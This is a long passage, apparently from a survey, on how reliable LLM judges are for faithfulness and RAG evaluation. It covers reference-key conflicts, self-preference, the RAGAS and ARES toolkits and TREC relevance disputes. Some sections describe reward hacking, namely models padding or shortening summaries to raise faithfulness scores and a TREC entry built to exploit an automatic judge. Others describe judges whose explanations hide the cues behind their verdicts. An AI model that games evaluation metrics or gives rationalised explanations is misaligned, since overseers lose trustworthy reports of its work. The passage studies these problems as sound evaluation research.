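GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer judges do much better when the two conflict. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen judges on quiz answers instead of summaries. Each judge received a question, an answer key and an answer, and decided whether the answer matched the key. The researchers then replaced the key with a wrong one. For example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either a random person, Joyce John II, or a plausible one, fellow goalkeeper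 Jens Lehmann. The table gives the judges' accuracy on science questions before and after the change.

| Judge | Random wrong key | Plausible wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

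A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and the typical mistake was to reject an answer that matched the new key. The judge's prior knowledge seems to cause the drop, which almost disappeared when the researchers used a wrong key that matched the judge's own answer. The drop was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned well.

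Lee and colleagues' conclusion that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem holds for model size, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same series. But of the two equally large versions of Qwen-3-30B, the one trained to reason before answering lost far less accuracy. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Better prompts helped GPT-4o much less. On the science questions, a firmer instruction to follow the key reduced its loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points with random keys, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the loss to 66.2 points with random keys and reduced it to 17.8 with plausible ones. Plausible keys are probably the better guide to checking summaries, because few real sources are absurd.

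Judges from 2026 still sometimes give verdicts that the evidence can't justify. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a test in which two judges received 300 claims, each with evidence written for other claims, so the correct response was to reach no verdict. A judge with 9 billion parameters gave 43 verdicts, 27 of which matched the correct label, and one with 27 billion gave 21, of which 17 matched. This suggests that the models were drawing on memory. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that LLM fact-checkers tend to keep their verdicts as researchers remove the supporting evidence. It proposes training checkers on examples with some of the evidence removed, so that the right verdict depends on what is left.

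### True and false additions

When a judge recognises that a detail added to a summary is true, it may overlook that the detail isn't in the source. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,336 news summaries in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. They started with correct summaries and added a short description after a name in about two thirds of them. For example, "a city of the United Kingdom" after "Belfast" is a true addition, and "a city in America" is a false one. The judge had to classify each summary as having a true addition, a false addition or neither.

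GPT-4o's F1 score, averaged over the three classes, was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of its errors in a version of the test that asked for step-by-step reasoning. In 19 cases, GPT-4o reported no hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed that the addition came from the source. In 9 cases, it called the addition false for lack of evidence. In the other 2, it made reasoning errors, such as identifying the addition correctly but then reaching a different verdict.

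Only the first kind of error distorts a simple faithfulness rate, because a true addition that the judge calls false still counts as unsupported. The descriptions were also harmless facts that many readers would accept. But an evaluator who wants to report true additions separately can't rely on a judge to identify them.

Retrieval helps somewhat. Qi and colleagues had the judge look for evidence first in the article and then, if something was missing, in an outside collection of facts. This corrected 11 of the 19 missed additions and raised GPT-4o's F1 score to 0.50. Using a larger model did not always help, as Qwen2.5-72B did no better than the 32-billion-parameter version. Qi and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so it is unclear whether the improvement that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-5 extends to this task.

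### Errors that newer judges still miss

A judge whose verdicts rarely change with style or length can still miss a change in meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style or length, while others changed the meaning in a direction that human annotators confirmed. The researchers collected a score from each judge and chose the cut-off for a verdict, so that they could compare all the judges at a similar level of stability. At that level, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning.

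All seven judges reacted less often to edits that made a claim more certain than to edits that widened its scope, by 12 percentage points on average. For example, if the evidence supports "The method may improve performance in this basin", one edit widens the claim to "all basins", while another makes it more certain, as in "substantially and consistently improves performance". Missing added certainty is a problem when checking summaries of research, because dropping a "may" is one of the easiest ways to overstate a finding. Lowering the threshold for changing the verdict would catch more of these edits, but would also produce more reactions to harmless ones. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites a 2024 test with 2,400 deliberately damaged answers, in which LLM judges also missed the loss of quality in more than half of cases.

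Extra information in the prompt can also make a judge miss errors it would otherwise find. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In some runs, it also saw a line from a register of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the register's entries, and for a deleted entry the line listed the old standard as still in force.

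| Judge | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The samples are small, but the drop recurred when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half. It also occurred when the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true. Warning the judge that the register was incomplete, or presenting the line as an unverified note, restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. These changes also brought back false alarms about older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. A team that gives its judge a database record along with the source should tell the judge about any known gaps in the record, and test it on cases where the record is wrong.

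### Long sources

In a long source, the judge has to find the relevant sentence before it can check a claim against it. When Kumar and colleagues hid the true source among ten irrelevant documents, the judge's catch rate fell by 2 to 5 points. When they gave it only the most relevant 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its full-text catch rate. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint only reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

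These results suggest that a judge should receive a selection of relevant passages. But if the program that picks the passages leaves out a sentence that qualifies a claim, the judge can't notice the omission. A small average loss also doesn't show how well judges handle a claim that depends on facts many pages apart. Better evidence would require people to read and label long summaries, but *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) notes that such labels are scarce. It had to test six metrics without them, using GPT-4o to write changes that preserved the meaning.

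### Preference for its own output

If a judge model favours its own text, a leaderboard that uses its scores will overrate it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) credits Panickssery and colleagues (2024) with being among the first to isolate this effect. Using news summaries, they found that models better at recognising their own output also preferred it more strongly. Other researchers have suggested that judges simply favour text they find predictable, including their own.

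A preference for one's own answer isn't a bias if the answer is better. Later studies therefore counted only cases where a judge chose its own answer over a better one. Roytburg and colleagues point out that this still doesn't prove self-preference. A model tends to write a bad answer when the question is hard for it, and on a hard question it may also judge badly, whoever wrote the answers. They added a control in which another model's equally poor answer takes the place of the judge's own:

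self-preference = P(judge picks its own poor answer) − P(judge picks another model's poor answer)

In both cases, the alternative is the same better answer. Repeating four earlier studies with this control eliminated about 90% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

The self-preference that remains after the control, which is specific to a model's own work, may matter more in stronger models. On one set of open-ended requests, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6%, of which 4.9 points remained after the control. The 32-billion-parameter version gave its own inferior answers a lower average probability, 22.3%, but 11.9 points of that remained. Nothing remained for the three smallest versions.

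*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each pick 20 story elements from the same list of 200. The models then rated the selections, including their own, from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average ratings. The difference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

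The labels on the selections had a clearer effect. When the prompt called a selection "your own", the average rating was about 0.4 points higher than when it attributed the selection to another model, whether or not the label was true. Leaving out any mention of the author may not be enough to remove this bias when judges rate ordinary text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding the models' names removed hardly any of this effect.

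The two findings are easier to reconcile if self-preference arises partly because a model makes the same errors when writing and judging. If a model has learned something false about a treatment, it will probably repeat the error in its answer and accept it when judging, even if it can't tell who wrote the answer. A model could also misread a sentence when summarising a document and misread it again when judging the summary. The judge should therefore come from a different developer than the model under test. Much of the apparent decline in self-preference since 2024 reflects better controls, so it shouldn't count as evidence that newer judges are fairer.

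### Agreement within a model family

Evaluators often combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is no more accurate than one judge and costs three times as much.

Judges from the same developer are closer to the second case. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026) had six models from three companies score 4,000 responses in simulated debates for qualities such as relevance and truthfulness. The scores from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had an average correlation of 0.84, and those from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had one of 0.77. Judges from different companies also agreed closely on most of the qualities, so a mixed panel reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

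The six judges' agreement with one another was a poor sign that they agreed with the human annotators. In one debate, a system was supposed to argue against a user who said that the Earth was round, but it took the user's side. The annotators failed its response on all four qualities, while all six judges passed it on all four. On the criterion closest to truthfulness, the judges' F1 scores against the human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.29, below the 0.38 that passing every response would have scored. Problems with the human labels for this criterion may partly explain the low scores, and judging a debate is less clear-cut than checking a claim against a passage.

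Miyaguchi and Johnston also tried to improve the panel with a statistical model that estimates each judge's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. It ranked the systems in the same order as the plain average. When judges share errors, their agreement doesn't show which of them is right, and finding out requires human labels. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites further studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, or models that behave in similar ways. A panel with two judges from one family may therefore give that family's models a small advantage, as well as counting one opinion twice.

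### Reasons that come after the verdict

An evaluator who reads a judge's explanation assumes that it gives the real reason for the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this assumption in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with 1,000 summaries, some by LLMs and some by older programs that copy sentences. The judge compared two summaries at a time, first without labels and then with labels naming the kind of system that wrote each one. The labels were correct in some runs, swapped in others, and in others replaced with impressive-looking badges that carried no information. Since the summaries stayed the same, any change in the verdict or explanation had to come from the labels or from random variation.

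The labels affected both the verdicts and the explanations. To study the explanations separately, Tapwal and colleagues took the cases where the verdict had not changed and measured how much the explanation's wording had changed, using the cosine similarity of embeddings. An explanation that shifts to fit a false label justifies the verdict rather than describing how the judge reached it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also reports that irrelevant cues changed judges' verdicts, sometimes sharply, but that the judges rarely mentioned the cues in their explanations. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini mentioned them less often than the open models did, though they were no less biased.

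The order in which two texts appear can bias an LLM judge. *VERITYGATE* (2026) describes a comparison in which one leading model chose the first text 83% of the time and never declared a tie, even though each text appeared first equally often. Running each comparison in both orders exposes this bias, and judging one text at a time avoids it.

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and can't change them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from those notes alone and ranks them by score. Labels had much less influence on this procedure than on an ordinary prompt. Asking for reasoning under fixed headings is a weaker safeguard, because the judge can still choose evidence to suit a conclusion it has already formed. A label could still affect which passages the judge quotes, so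 locked notes don't guarantee a sound verdict.

### Wording, runs and versions

A judge's results depend partly on its instructions. The prompt in *ConsistencyGate* (2026) tells the judge not to use outside knowledge, while the prompt in *WinSyn* (2026) tells it to mark common knowledge as supported. If a source mentions Paris and an answer adds that Paris is the capital of France, a judge that follows the first prompt will reject the addition and one that follows the second will accept it. The *WinSyn* prompt also gives half a point for partly supported claims, which would fail under the *ConsistencyGate* prompt. Both prompts produce a score between 0 and 1 for how well a source supports a text, so a reader who saw only the scores could easily take them for the same measurement.

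Vague criteria also cause disagreement. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six judges assessed whether cited web pages were relevant to a claim and whether they supported it. The judges split on 378 decisions, 263 of which concerned relevance. They disagreed most often when a page was on the right subject but contradicted the claim, because the instructions did not say whether such a page was relevant. Clarifying the instructions for that case would probably help more than adding another judge.

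A new version of a judge can change the results even when the prompt stays the same. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot, scored the same answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 and then with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The measured rate rose from 0.25 to 0.56 for Haiku's answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 for a Llama model's. The two models were practically tied under the Haiku judge but 15 points apart under Sonnet. Haiku may have been lenient towards its own answers, or the Llama model's faults may have been of a kind that both judges could detect.

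A judge may also give different verdicts on the same text in separate runs, because LLMs usually choose their words partly at random. This affects single verdicts more than averages. Suppose that 40 out of 500 answers are so borderline that either verdict is equally likely. The overall rate will typically vary by only about 0.6 percentage points between runs, but about 20 answers will get a different verdict the second time. Chae and colleagues ran every judgment three times and averaged the scores. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation, but users of hosted models don't always have that option. Shah and colleagues accessed three of their judges through a service that sets the temperature itself and doesn't disclose it.

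Repeated runs can't correct for a change of model. The best protection is to record the exact version and prompt, and to test every new judge on a set of human-labelled answers before it replaces the old one. If the new judge gives a different rate on those answers, the team can rescore its earlier results or start a new series.

### When the score becomes the target

Developers also use faithfulness scores as rewards in training. The model then learns to do whatever raises the score, even where the metric is mistaken. If MiniCheck were the reward, a model could gain about as much by adding "the document discusses" as by correcting an error. It could also write very short summaries, leaving out any claim that might fail the check. Jiang and colleagues had exploited FActScore in a similar way with GPT-2's padded biographies.

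Kumar and colleagues measured what happens when a system revises its answers based on criticism from a judge that can't see the requirements those answers must meet. The system wrote an answer and revised it after receiving the judge's criticism, and then a program checked the result. This process puts the system under pressure to satisfy the judge, much as training would, although the model itself doesn't change. The main test used instructions with checkable requirements, such as a length limit.

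| Feedback to the system | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 84% |
| Criticism from a judge that had not seen the instructions | 70% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
| A correct list of the failed requirements | 90% |

The uninformed criticism did more harm with each round. Criticism was nearly as harmful when the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements, as could happen if a company keeps its rules in a separate prompt. In a question-answering test, which is closer to checking faithfulness, the judge saw the question but not the source material, and the system again ended up worse than it started. On arithmetic problems, any loss was too small to distinguish from chance. A judge that has the source should do less harm, but it will still pass on its false alarms, and a system that acts on one may delete a correct claim.

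A judge's instructions can also distort the data that a model learns from. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. GPT-5 mini scored how closely the worse answer in each pair agreed with the better one and with the source article. Its prompt said to ignore differences in detail, so vague answers that made little use of the article received high scores. The researchers corrected this by multiplying the judge's score by

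min(1, *v*_worse / *v*_better)

where *v* measures how far an answer draws on the wording of the source. If the better answer has a *v* of 0.6 and the worse one 0.3, the score is halved. This penalises vagueness, but it also gives the model a reason to copy. A developer who trains with such a score needs a separate check on the finished model, preferably by people who also look at what the summaries leave out.

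## Evaluating retrieval-augmented answers

A summariser receives its source from the user, but a RAG system retrieves its own and can retrieve bad passages. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect passage. A faithfulness score can't detect this error, so evaluators also have to assess the passages, the answer's correctness and completeness, and any citations.

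### Tracing a wrong answer

Suppose the user in the earlier permit example also asks how long the permit lasts. The current page lists a price of £25 and a duration of one year, and an old page still in the collection lists a price of £20 and the same duration.

| Page retrieved | Answer | Faithful | Correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | "£20, for one year" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Current | "£25, for two years" | No | No | Yes |
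| Current | "£25" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Old | "£25, for one year" | No | Yes | Yes |

The "£20" answer is a retrieval failure, and a better model would probably give the same answer from the same page. The "two years" answer is a generation failure, because the model had the right page and misreported it. An evaluator who isn't sure which stage failed can give the model the right page and repeat the question. If the answer is now correct, retrieval was probably at fault.

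Relevance scores would not necessarily flag the old page either. The page is about permits and answers both parts of the question, so a judge who doesn't know about the newer page would call it relevant.

### RAGAS

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, describe a toolkit that scores RAG systems without reference answers. In their version, GPT-3.5 measures faithfulness in two steps:

1. It splits the answer into short statements.
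2. It reads the retrieved passages, writes a brief explanation for each statement and decides whether the passages support it.

The score is the number of supported statements *V* divided by the number of all statements *S*:

*F* = |*V*| / |*S*|

If the answer is "A permit costs £25, lasts two years and can be renewed online", and the page supports the price and online renewal but not the two years, *F* is 2/3, and the answer fails under the strict rule.

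To measure answer relevance, the LLM is given only the answer and generates several questions that the answer could fit. The toolkit converts these and the real question to embeddings, then averages the cosine similarities between each generated question and the real one. With three generated questions and similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. The answer "£25" would lead to questions about the price but not the duration, which should lower its score. But "£5, for one year" would score as well as the correct answer, because this measure doesn't check whether the answer is true.

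For context relevance, the LLM picks out the sentences that help answer the question, and the score is their share of all retrieved sentences. A ten-sentence page with two useful sentences scores 0.2 even if those two contain everything the user needs. The measure detects irrelevant text, which makes a system more expensive and can distract the model, but it doesn't detect missing information.

Es and colleagues tested RAGAS on 50 questions about events that happened after the model's training data ended. To test faithfulness, they had ChatGPT answer each question once with the relevant Wikipedia text and once without it, and annotators chose the more faithful answer. RAGAS scores matched the annotators' choices 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT was simply prompted for a score from 0 to 10. This was an easy test, since a model without the text would have little information about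 such recent events, and it doesn't show how well RAGAS would detect one wrong date in an otherwise good answer. Agreement with annotators was 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance, where ChatGPT often struggled to pick the crucial sentences from long passages.

Later tools have changed the set of scores. *ragR* (2026), an R package, replaces context relevance with context precision and context recall, which help separate irrelevant passages from incomplete ones. Its logs also include a reference answer for each question, so it loses one of the original toolkit's main conveniences, which was working without reference answers.

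### ARES and its trained judges

RAGAS uses the same handwritten prompts for every collection of documents. *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) instead trains three small classifiers on the operator's own documents, one each for context relevance, answer faithfulness and answer relevance.

An LLM first writes questions and answers from the passages. The evaluation system discards any question that doesn't retrieve its own passage as the top result. It creates negative examples by pairing questions with the wrong passages or answers, and by having the LLM write answers that contradict the passage. After training on these examples, the classifiers score a sample of the RAG system's output. A method called prediction-powered inference then corrects for the classifiers' errors and gives a margin of error, which needs about 150 human-labelled examples.

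In the main test, ARES was 59.3 percentage points more accurate than RAGAS on context relevance and 14.4 points more accurate on answer relevance. However, the comparison favoured ARES. The researchers chose the test's irrelevant passages the same way they had made many of ARES's training examples, by taking passages from the same document as the right one or from a random document. In addition, RAGAS measured how much of a passage is useful, which is slightly different from whether it is relevant at all.

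The main test of ARES left out faithfulness because its datasets had no human-labelled hallucinations. On a separate dataset that had them, ARES estimated the share of hallucinated answers to within 2.5 points. That is accurate enough for many comparisons between systems, but the judge can still be wrong about many individual answers when the overall estimate is close.

### RAGTruth's labelled spans

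Both toolkits produce scores for whole answers. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark the exact words that the source does not support. Six LLMs each responded to 2,965 requests, and two annotators marked every response. The annotators agreed more often on whether a response contained unsupported text (91.8% of responses) than on exactly where it was (78.8% of spans).

According to one passage, 3D ultrasounds are best between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, with the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. A model's answer recommended weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". Both numbers in the answer come from the passage, but the model attached them to the wrong statement.

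The annotators sorted spans into conflicts with the source and baseless additions, and divided each group into evident and subtle cases. Additions were much more common than conflicts, especially in answers to questions.

| Task | Responses | Share with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Answering everyday questions from three passages | 5,934 | 29.1% |
| Describing a business from structured data and reviews | 6,198 | 68.6% |
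| Summarising CNN/DailyMail articles | 3,768 | 30.9% |
| Summarising recent news | 1,890 | 27.6% |

Part of the high hallucination rate for business descriptions comes from a labelling rule. When a data field was empty, models often wrote that the business lacked that feature. Niu and colleagues counted this as a hallucination, since an empty field means only that nobody recorded the information. They also counted true statements that the source didn't contain, but gave both kinds of span an extra label so that other researchers can exclude them.

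The hallucination rate depended as much on the model as on the task. GPT-4 hallucinated in 48 of its 989 answers to questions (5%), while Llama-2-7B did so in 510 (52%). Researchers still use the collection, for example in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). All its responses come from 2023 models, so a detector that does well on it may be worse at finding current models' errors.

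### Whether the cited passage supports the sentence

Many RAG systems add citations so that users can check an answer. Checking the citations requires a narrower test than faithfulness to everything retrieved. If a system retrieves five pages and takes a fact from page 2 but cites page 4, the answer is faithful, but a user who follows the citation won't find the fact. Rashkin and colleagues' "according to the source" test applies here too. They call a statement that passes it "attributable to identified sources" (AIS).

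A system can go wrong by giving bad citations or by giving too few. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, measure these separately. Each sentence and its cited passage get 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none:

weighted precision = points / number of citations judged

weighted recall = points / number of sentences

Here is an invented answer about permits:

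| Sentence | Support from the cited page | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "A permit costs £25." | Full | 1 |
| "It lasts one year and covers two cars." | Partial | 0.5 |
| "Students pay half." | None | 0 |
| "You can renew it online." | No citation | 0 |

Precision is 1.5/3 = 0.5, and recall is 1.5/4 = 0.38. One system in the study had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.45, so about a third of its sentences probably had no citation. The strict rule would give no half points.

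The systems could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence, but the judges checked only the first, to save money. A sentence that combined facts from two passages and cited both could therefore be rated partially supported at best. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) instead checks citations against claims smaller than a sentence, and extends the method to images, audio and video.

### Nuggets and completeness in the TREC RAG track

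The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute. Its 2024 RAG track used 301 questions from Bing's search logs and a collection of 113 million passages. In one task, the organisers gave every team the same passages, so differences in the answers came from generation alone. In another, teams retrieved their own passages.

The track measured completeness with nuggets, which are short facts that a good answer should contain. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, explain how GPT-4o can do work that human assessors had done since 2003. It reads the relevant passages, lists up to 30 nuggets, marks each as "vital" or merely "okay", and keeps the 20 most important. It then checks which ones an answer contains. These are five of the nuggets for a question about African rulers' part in the triangular trade, with the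 verdicts on one answer:

| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans | Vital | Yes |
| They fought wars to take more captives | Vital | No |
| They traded captives for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| The trade depended on them for its scale | Vital | Yes |
| The trade increased slavery within Africa | Okay | Partly |

The track's main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully contains, here 2/4 = 0.5. Counting all five nuggets gives 2/5 = 0.4. An answer with many made-up claims could still score 1, so the nugget score complements a faithfulness score but can't replace it.

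Pradeep and colleagues compared the automatic scores with scores from a partly manual process, in which GPT-4o drafted the nuggets and assessors edited them and matched them to the answers. Kendall's tau between the two rankings of systems was 0.89, but it averaged only 0.49 within single questions. That average rose to 0.66 when people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o did only the matching. Editing took an assessor about an hour per question, compared with two and a half hours for writing nuggets from scratch. A team that wants to know why particular answers failed should therefore probably have people work on the nuggets rather than the matching.

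### GPT-4o and human assessors on support

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors at judging whether cited passages supported the sentences in answers from 45 entries. When the assessors labelled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs from scratch, their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. Based on the published totals for each label, about 34% would match by chance, which gives a κ of roughly 0.33. GPT-4o labelled 18% of the pairs as having no support, compared with 35% for the assessors. The two sets of labels still ranked the entries similarly, with a tau above 0.79.

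In a second condition, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The label may have helped them notice evidence, or they may have deferred to GPT-4o.

Another person re-examined 537 of the disagreements without seeing either label, and agreed with GPT-4o in about half the cases and with the original assessor in about a third. The assessors had sometimes missed a statement in the middle of a passage, or accepted a sentence that they seemed to know was true. GPT-4o sometimes gave partial support to a sentence because the passage was on the same theme, or overlooked the end of a sentence. Since only one person checked the labels, and only in disputed cases, the result doesn't show that GPT-4o is the better judge overall, but the 56% match does understate its accuracy because some of the mismatches were the assessors' mistakes. Llama-3.1 agreed with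 GPT-4o even more often, but this is weaker evidence because LLMs tend to share errors.

### The dispute over relevance judgments

To score retrieval, someone has to decide which passages are relevant to each question. Soboroff (2024) reports in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that this usually takes six contractors two to four weeks for one TREC track. An LLM can do it much faster, but researchers disagree about whether it should.

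Shivani Upadhyay and other organisers of the 2024 track argued that UMBRELA, an LLM-based tool, could replace fully manual judgments for measuring retrieval systems' overall performance. They ranked the systems using UMBRELA's judgments and again using NIST's, and found a tau of 0.89 between the two rankings. Having people help the LLM didn't bring its rankings closer to the manual ones, so they saw no obvious benefit from the extra work. Their argument can hold even if the LLM misjudges some passages. Human assessors also disagree about relevance, and Soboroff himself cites a 1998 study in which those disagreements did not affect the order of systems.

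Soboroff, who works at NIST but writes in a personal capacity, objects to using LLMs to judge relevance because he sees judging relevance and retrieving passages as the same task. If an LLM were the best judge of relevance, a developer would use it to retrieve. The scores also can't show that a system is better than the judge, because a system that finds a useful passage loses points when the LLM wrongly rejects it. He accepts that human judgments have the same limit, but search systems are supposed to serve people's needs. He would allow an LLM judge that has information the tested systems lack, for example from training on human judgments of the same questions, and he suggests using LLMs to look for human assessors' mistakes.

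*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already raised the worry about circularity and a possible reply, that the judge may be too expensive to use for retrieval. But this reply fails if a system uses the LLM only to reorder a short list of passages, which is now common.

Clarke and Dietz (2024) give evidence from the 2024 track in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. A team from Clarke's university entered a system designed to exploit automatic judging. The system pooled passages from 15 searches and used GPT-4o to choose the best. UMBRELA ranked it 5th, but human assessors ranked it 28th. Clarke and Dietz also found that the high overall tau depended partly on weak systems that any judge could identify. Among the top 20 systems, tau was 0.51, which means the two methods ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently.

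They then simulated a future in which every system uses UMBRELA to reorder its results. This improved the systems, according to the human judgments. But among the 60 best, tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the human one fell to 0.63, and among the best five it was −0.40. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA as the judge, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human judges.

The simulation is an extreme case, because the systems used the same labels that later scored them. Developers would normally have a different model or prompt from the judge's. The figures for the top systems are also uncertain, since people had judged only 27 questions, and any two methods will agree less about nearly equal systems. The entry that exploited the judge is stronger evidence, because it had no access to UMBRELA's labels and still gained 23 places.

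Both sides accept that LLM judgments separate good systems from bad ones, at least while few systems include the LLM that judges them. They disagree about whether that is enough. It may be enough for a single evaluation of a varied group of systems. But a benchmark that researchers will reuse for years has to detect small improvements among the best systems, including systems built from newer LLMs, and the evidence that LLM judgments can do this is much weaker.

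The 2025 track repeated the comparison with several newer LLMs as judges. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) again reports close agreement on the ranking of systems and much more scatter on single questions. In its published scores for the top 30 passages, the same ten entries led both the human and the automatic ranking, with the same two in the top two places, but 11 of the 45 pairs among the ten were in the opposite order, giving a tau of 0.51. Several of these entries were too close for 22 questions to separate them reliably. In a new task where teams submitted their own automatic relevance judgments, the best entries reached an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the assessors. Human relevance judgments made the later nugget scores more reliable.

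Upadhyay and colleagues found that an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked systems on support much as the assessors did. The circularity objection also applies here, because a system that deletes every sentence its judge rejects will get a perfect support score from that judge, even if the judge missed some unsupported sentences.

### A test on public health guidance

A judge can also be reliable on one criterion but not on another. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested RAG systems on questions about 687 UK government documents on public health. Two expert reviewers and GPT-OSS-120B each assessed the same 100 answers. An answer was faithful if it added nothing that was not in the guidance, and factually consistent if the parts based on the guidance were accurate and kept its intended meaning.

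| Criterion | κ between reviewers | κ, judge and reviewer 1 | κ, judge and reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The judge agreed with the reviewers on faithfulness as well as they agreed with each other, but its agreement on factual consistency was not clearly better than chance. In the terms used for summaries, it could recognise extrinsic hallucinations but not intrinsic ones. κ would be unstable if only a few answers were distorted, but the reviewers reached 0.46 with each other on the same sample. The distinction between the two types of error matters in this field because an answer that changes a recommended dose may do more harm than one that adds a harmless tip.

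The study also shows that models can score much higher on correctness than on faithfulness. On multiple-choice questions, ten of the eleven models scored above 95% with retrieved passages. When they wrote free answers, the judge rated at most 64% of any model's answers as faithful. But the models had received up to 15 passages, while the judge saw only the one the question was based on, so it counted statements supported only by other retrieved passages as unfaithful. The true rate of faithfulness to everything retrieved is probably higher.

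The same problem affects another finding, that faithfulness scores fell sharply when the key passage was lower in the list of results. Feldman and colleagues conclude that models rely more on passages near the top. That may be true, but a model that does so could still be perfectly faithful to those passages.

### Outdated and conflicting passages

Public health guidance changes as evidence accumulates, and RAG is attractive partly because an agency can update the documents without retraining the model. This works only if the agency removes old versions or the system can recognise them. If the system retrieves both permit pages, the old page supports "£20" and the current one contradicts it. RAGAS's prompt covers only whether the passages support a statement and includes no rule for conflicts. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* had to run RAGAS on one document at a time because of length limits.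 A checker run this way can find support for "£20" on the old page without comparing that page with the current one.

The judge's instructions should state which source takes precedence and give the date of each page. Dates on the documents were enough for the strongest judges in Shah and colleagues' test to catch nearly every outdated citation. If no rule can settle the conflict, a good answer reports both figures and cites the source of each. A current page can also conflict with an outdated fact in the model's memory, which is one reason Niu and colleagues counted unsupported additions as hallucinations even when they might be true.

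### Checking citations against full sources

TREC's judges compared each sentence with a passage of about 500 to 1,000 characters, but on the open web a citation may lead to a long report or a scientific paper. SAFE relies on short search-engine extracts, which may leave out the sentence that supports or contradicts a claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark whose judge opens the cited source, including PDF files.

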